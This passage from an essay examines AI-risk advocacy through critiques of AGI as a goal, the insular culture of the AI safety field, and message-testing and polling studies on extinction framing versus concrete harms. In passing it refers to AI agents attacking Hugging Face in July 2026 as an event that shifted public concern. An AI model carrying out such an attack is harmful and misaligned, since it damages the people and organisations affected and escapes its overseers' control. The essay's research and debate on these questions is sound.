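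Gebru and Torres's practical proposal doesn't depend on the history either. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, because nobody can properly test a machine that is supposed to do everything. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on the history of eugenics. It argues that researchers disagree so much about what AGI means that pursuing it has confused the field instead of uniting it.

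### How a community comes to agree

Brennan concedes that people who mostly talk to each other can stop noticing their controversial assumptions. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined how this might happen in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, and look at how it forms its beliefs through web forums and career advice, AI forecasts, research papers, and competitions with cash prizes.

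Their introduction follows an imaginary computer science student. She joins a university club that reads *Superintelligence*, finds forums where people debate the future of AI, and decides on a career in reducing its risks. She gets a job at a company that builds language models, and in her spare time reads safety papers posted on the same forums. Eventually she realises that this community has shaped most of her important decisions and is starting to shape what governments think.

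Each part of the system supports the others. Forecasts that AGI will arrive soon make a career in safety look urgent, career advice leads people into research, and their papers give the forums more to discuss. Prizes and grants pay people to take part, and the FTX Future Fund greatly increased the money available in 2022. Members then take jobs in companies, universities and government, so officials may hear the same view from several people without realising they learned it in the same place. In a talk at UC Santa Cruz (2025), Ahmed asked how AGI had gone from a niche thought experiment to something policymakers treat as inevitable.

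Other fields, including climate science, also train students, share assumptions and hire people who agree with them, and climate scientists are right about climate change. The test is whether anyone outside the field can catch a mistake. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that safety researchers escaped academia's problems by building their own institutions, but may also have lost some of its strengths. Garfinkel, an insider, had likewise suspected that people in the field deferred to each other too much.

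In 2016 Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy wrote that no existing field had the relevant expertise on the risks of advanced AI, and the funder then helped to create such a field. That was reasonable if he was right. But when researchers supported by the same funder agree that the danger is serious, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached that view independently. Hinton's change of mind in 2023 is stronger evidence because he came from mainstream AI research.

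### Accountability for present systems

*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) is a position paper from AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates how automated systems affect people. It argues that AGI and longtermism are both abstractions that distract people from governing the AI that already exists. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp say they take long-term risks seriously, but they object to treating AGI as the only thing that matters.

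Critics identify three weaknesses in AI-risk advocacy. The first is determinism. If everyone assumes that AGI is coming, people ask how to make it safe, and nobody asks whether they want it or who should decide. The second is false precision. Experts' estimates about an unprecedented technology are guesses, unlike the odds of a coin toss, and multiplying them by a vast number of future people can make any present injustice look trivial. The third is an illusion of neutrality. Nearly everyone opposes extinction, so making its prevention the priority seems uncontroversial, but the calculation favours harms that are easy to count over rights and dignity.

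For example, human rights violations could weaken democracy, which could leave countries unable to cooperate, which could prevent them from dealing with some later threat to civilisation. Loi and colleagues think this is about as plausible a route to collapse as AI with the wrong goals. They suspect longtermists neglect it because it has too many steps to model, although they admit this needs more research.

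The objection to enormous numbers applies to longtermism, especially strong longtermism, and much less to advocates who leave out future generations. Shulman and Thornley, for example, counted only American lives and used the government's ordinary methods. The objection to uncertain probabilities applies to both longtermism and the AGI-specific case, which depends even more heavily on a forecast.

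The complaint about determinism is fair when applied to advocates who say that AGI is inevitable and that the only question is whether careful people build it. It doesn't fit Yudkowsky and Soares or the Future of Life Institute, who argue that governments can choose to stop superintelligence from being built. Their demands also weaken another of AlgorithmWatch's claims, that worrying about extinction costs AI companies nothing in the short term, because a ban or a long pause would cost those companies a great deal.

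AlgorithmWatch does the kind of work it would like more people to do. It tests whether chatbots spread false information before elections, investigates the working conditions of people who train AI, and develops methods for judging how a system will affect people's rights. None of this requires a view about superintelligence. Some of it, such as forcing companies to explain what their systems do, might also help with more powerful AI.

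The charge of wrong focus is partly about where attention goes, which researchers can measure. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5% of papers to 6.4% and overtook research on AI ethics. Harms that affect society directly were mentioned in 11% of safety papers, compared with 78% of ethics papers, and eight of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

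Part of the contrast comes from the method. Silva and Oduro defined ethics papers as those about harm to people and groups, and put each paper in only one category, so a study of such harm would usually count as ethics. The number of papers per year also nearly tripled, so the number of safety papers could grow without the number of ethics papers falling. The figure for race is harder to explain this way, because researchers could easily study whether a safety measure works equally well for everyone.

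Some well-known advocates rank the problems against each other. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who was asked in 2023 about dangers such as biometric surveillance and answered that once we're all extinct, other issues "cease to even matter". That is true, but it justifies ignoring surveillance only if people have to choose between addressing it and preventing extinction. Experiments can test whether hearing about extinction makes the public care less about present harms.

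## What message tests and polls show

Alexander assumed that a warning about AI would persuade more people than an argument about future generations. MacAskill replied under *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* that, in message tests by the research group Rethink Priorities, educated members of the public reacted about equally well to longtermism and to existential risk.

One of the three most popular messages cited Covid as a reason to prepare for other threats to humanity's long-term future. Another was that your children or grandchildren could well face some disaster, even if any particular disaster is unlikely in a given year. The third was about a good future for the next few generations. Two of the three are about danger, and none is based on equal concern for strangers in the far future, so the results don't clearly favour either side. "Global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk"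 did a fair amount better than "existential risk" as names for the danger.

Rethink hadn't tested a message about AI. The closest question was how much the government should prepare for each of about ten risks, and AI came last. MacAskill didn't think the ranking meant much. He gave no sponsor, sample size or scores for any of these tests, and a reader who looked for them on Rethink's website couldn't find them.

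### Longtermism and AI safety side by side

In November 2024 Rethink published three pilot studies under the title *Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism*. According to the proposal for the studies, Manifund's *Experiments to test EA longtermist framings and branding*, the debate rested largely on speculation.

Donors on Manifund, a funding website, paid for part of the work. Open Philanthropy's *Rethink Priorities Effective Altruism Brand Strategy Research* lists a further grant of $88,240 under global catastrophic risks capacity building. Zabel's team took that name in 2023, when it dropped "longtermism" from its title, so one sponsor had already made the change that the results later supported.

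In the most relevant study, Rethink Priorities showed about 1,200 British adults the names and short descriptions of several causes and ideas, and asked how much they liked each on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Item | Average rating | People expected to rate AI safety higher |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 6.00 | |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 | about 51% |
| Effective giving | 5.65 | 61% |
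| Longtermism | 4.75 | about 78% |

Longtermism also came last when people chose what they would like to learn more about. Its average rating was still above the scale's midpoint of 4, though, which means people mildly liked it on average.

Another study suggests that the name was only part of longtermism's problem. Rethink split about 2,100 American adults into three groups, which rated the names alone, the descriptions alone, or both together. Longtermism did poorly in all three. Its description was close to MacAskill's weaker definition but referred to a future "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away". The description of catastrophic risk listed pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids. Rethink's researchers thought the contrast between concrete threats and an abstract view might explain part of the gap in ratings, and they warned that a different longtermist message could do better.

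These results are bad for MacAskill's guess that longtermism is at least as appealing as existential risk, but they are less good for the AGI-specific case than they look. "AI safety" is an agreeable name, and a person can like it without believing that a superintelligence might kill everyone. In the remaining study, about 1,400 American adults saw each cause in either a mild or a more controversial description. The mild one for AI was about making advanced systems safe through research and regulation, and the other was about threats that could cause human extinction. People generally liked the controversial descriptions less. (Pandemics were an exception, even though the controversial version mentioned the destruction of humanity.)

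Rethink also set up prediction markets to see whether people could predict the results. The markets' forecasts were wrong on four of six questions. One forecast, for example, was that the British public would like effective giving more than AI safety. Six questions is a small sample, and none of the forecasts was very confident, but MacAskill seems to have been right that guessing is unreliable.

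### Extinction against jobs and children

The most discouraging result for people who want to warn about extinction comes from campaigners who share their concern. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. The lead researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public to demand rules for AI, and they worked with colleagues at Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations.

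The study tested three messages on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four messages chosen at random, so they saw every message about three times, alongside different messages. For each question, they picked the message that would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative, and the one that would make them least likely to. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from approving of everything.

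Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored modestly, and those about inequality, mental health and existential risk did worse, with existential risk last. Trippenbach and colleagues say in their abstract that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in their detailed results it was worst or second-worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

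Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result partly by psychology. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their lives. These are reasonable guesses based on research in other fields, but the researchers admit they have no direct evidence that the same things happen with AI.

Three messages are also a small sample of what an advocate could say about extinction. In the mental health theme, one odd message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, lowered the theme's average. Without it, the theme would have scored about zero, the middle of the scale. Poorly chosen extinction messages could have had a similar effect, though Trippenbach and colleagues found that a message's theme generally mattered more than its style.

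The scores are also relative, so a message can come last and still persuade many people. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes existential risk as last on the public's list of AI concerns, but the participants ranked messages by how likely they were to act on each one. Someone could consider extinction the worst danger and still be more likely to sign a petition about their job.

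Trippenbach and colleagues want to start with everyday harms and use the resulting pressure to get safety testing, audits and liability rules that would also help against catastrophes. They concede that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots. In Transformer's article, the commentator Anton Leicht worries that a movement built on popular complaints would drop existential risk altogether. MacAskill had the same worry about advocates who promote a means instead of a goal, though the goal at risk here is the AGI-specific case.

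### Do extinction warnings crowd out other worries?

Critics such as AlgorithmWatch say that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI does now. Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists from the University of Zurich, tested this on individuals in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain.

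One group read five news headlines, with short lead texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. For consistency, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated AI's capabilities, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

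The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their effect on worry about present harms was less tidy:

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

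Only the first +0.18 is clearly distinguishable from chance after correcting for the many comparisons. The −0.42 is what the distraction theory predicts, and it very nearly passed the same test, but it disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the experiment with more people. They conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, a slightly weaker claim than the one in their title. People in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than a catastrophe.

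*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post sympathetic to AI-risk advocacy, goes too far in treating the result as showing that the distraction claim is false. The experiments leave open what happens to funding, regulation and the agendas of institutions, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Grant money and committee time used for one concern aren't available for another, even if readers can worry about both. Silva and Oduro's count of research papers is closer to that question, although it can't show what caused the change.

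### Polls from 2025 and 2026

Poll results on human extinction from AI vary widely with the question asked. The Argument polled 3,008 registered American voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and 27% said that AI was likely to make humanity extinct (*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026).

In September, Politico published a poll of 2,064 American adults. The London firm Public First conducted it online from 13 to 15 September, within days of Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% said that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, which add up to the widely quoted 63%. That share was fairly similar across the two parties, at about six in ten Trump voters and seven in ten Harris voters.

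The same month, 73% of respondents to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

| Poll | What people were saying | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument | Extinction from AI is likely | 27% |
| Politico | The risk is significant or almost certain | 37% |
| Politico | The risk is at least moderate | 63% |
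| Quinnipiac | They are at least somewhat concerned | 73% |

Events between June and September may explain some of the difference, but wording probably explains much of it. A person who puts the risk at 5% might call it moderate and be very concerned, but wouldn't call extinction likely. That person accepts Nanda's version of the AGI-specific case, which needs only a 1% chance, and rejects Yudkowsky and Soares's.

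The public also appears more worried about people misusing AI than about what Bostrom feared, AI causing harm on its own. When Quinnipiac asked respondents to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing it on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly found that most people worried about AI acting by itself, but even more people worried about misuse. Advocates who cite the 73% as evidence of public concern about the alignment problem are therefore claiming too much.

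Wording affects answers to policy questions at least as much. Politico's respondents preferred pausing development to continuing it, by 48% to 31%. As Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor* explains, the pause option included the claim that AI was already good enough, and the option to continue mentioned AI's benefits. When Quinnipiac offered four choices, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Many people who choose a pause over continuing at full speed presumably want something in between.

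Support for regulation depends less on who conducts the poll. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. The institute is an advocacy group with an interest in finding such support, but 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents also supported independent safety standards, even if these slowed development. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in an AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

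### Agreeing, ranking and acting

In 2023, 59% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, though agreeing in a poll didn't commit them to anything, and 26% disagreed, according to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. The most common objection was that other problems, especially climate change, mattered more. The statement hadn't claimed that AI risk mattered more than other problems, so these respondents were ranking causes unprompted.

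When pollsters do ask for a ranking, AI falls sharply. Only 6% of voters polled by The Argument named it as one of their top two issues. Among those who thought extinction likely, more than nine in ten left AI out, and they made up a quarter of all voters polled. The poll doesn't show whether they didn't quite mean their first answer or saw no connection between the danger and anything a politician could do.

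Action is harder still, and hardly anyone has measured it. Trippenbach and colleagues asked people which message would make them most likely to act, but didn't check whether anyone acted. People in their focus groups cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often felt it was up to them to retrain. That gives some reason to doubt that they would act. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to sign a petition for responsible AI, though their article is about beliefs.

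Protest turnout is a cruder measure than message tests or polls. In March 2026, according to Transformer, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people marched against the AI race in San Francisco. Alex McCoy, an organiser at the advocacy group Humans First, said conversations about extinction would never bring hundreds of people out, but jobs, surveillance and data centres might. The low turnout fits his view, but it doesn't show that the same organisers would have drawn a bigger crowd with another message.

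The right measure also depends on the advocate's goal. A campaign for a law needs millions of people to agree and some of them to care, but Zabel and Nanda were trying to recruit a few people who would spend their careers on the problem. An idea that most of the public finds dull might still appeal strongly to one person in ten thousand, and an average rating of 4.75 doesn't show whether longtermism is such an idea.

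### Tests from before the summer of 2026

All the message experiments described so far took place before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Trippenbach and colleagues thought extinction messages failed partly because people had never experienced anything like an AI out of control. If they were right, those messages should work better now that there is an example. People also judge a danger by how easily they can think of an example, so Trippenbach and colleagues recommended stories about real harm.

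A later set of focus groups supports the same conclusion. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions in July and August in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to messages about AI. The story that worked with all of them began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to the Hugging Face attack, and ended with future catastrophes. Mentioning catastrophe may therefore work at the end of a message, even if opening with it doesn't. However, focus groups are small, and these didn't produce a score comparable with the 2025 results.

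Attention has grown. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a September Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults in which 69% had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown. The Argument's 6% predates that news and may now be too low.

General opinion of AI has changed less than the headlines suggest. In April 2025, 44% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. By September 2026 the share was 53%, but it had been almost the same in March, before the summer's events. A survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) in February and March also found far more pessimists than optimists. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, the share who thought AI was bad for society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

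Nolan and Forlini suggest that hostility to AI grew after the Trump administration began attacking effective altruism, and they cite the 63% figure from Politico's poll. A single poll can't show growth, and Public First was collecting answers for it the week the attacks began. The attacks may instead have changed how people react to the name "effective altruism". When Rethink tested the name in 2024, most of the public had little reason to connect it with either party.

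### The missing experiment

None of these studies directly compares the wider ethical case for reducing AI risk with the AGI-specific case. Rethink came closest, but it compared longtermism, a moral view, with the name of a cause, and people who rated longtermism weren't reading an argument about AI. Trippenbach and colleagues compared extinction with other harms from AI, but didn't address whose lives should count.

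Two small studies show that arguments specific to AGI can make people more concerned about AI risk. In a pilot by Noah Wilson, 52% of people said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophe after spending three minutes reading an explanation of superintelligence based on an analogy by Ajeya Cotra. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard event in March about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe loss of human power rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimate and none raised it.

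People who go to such an event are not typical, as their starting estimate of 50% shows. They also answered the second survey just after hearing the case. Neither study had a group that heard about future generations instead, so a longtermist talk might have persuaded people just as much.

A direct test would give one random group the argument about AI alone, give another the same argument with future generations added, and record what people then did. If 2% of one group signed up for a course and 3% of the other did, researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Rethink's three American groups had around 700 each. In 2024 Rethink planned to show each person one realistic advertisement and measure their interest in joining a mailing list, which would be closer to the decision that Alexander and MacAskill were arguing about. To test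 MacAskill's prediction that people recruited through fear would drift away, researchers would also have to check who was still involved several years later.
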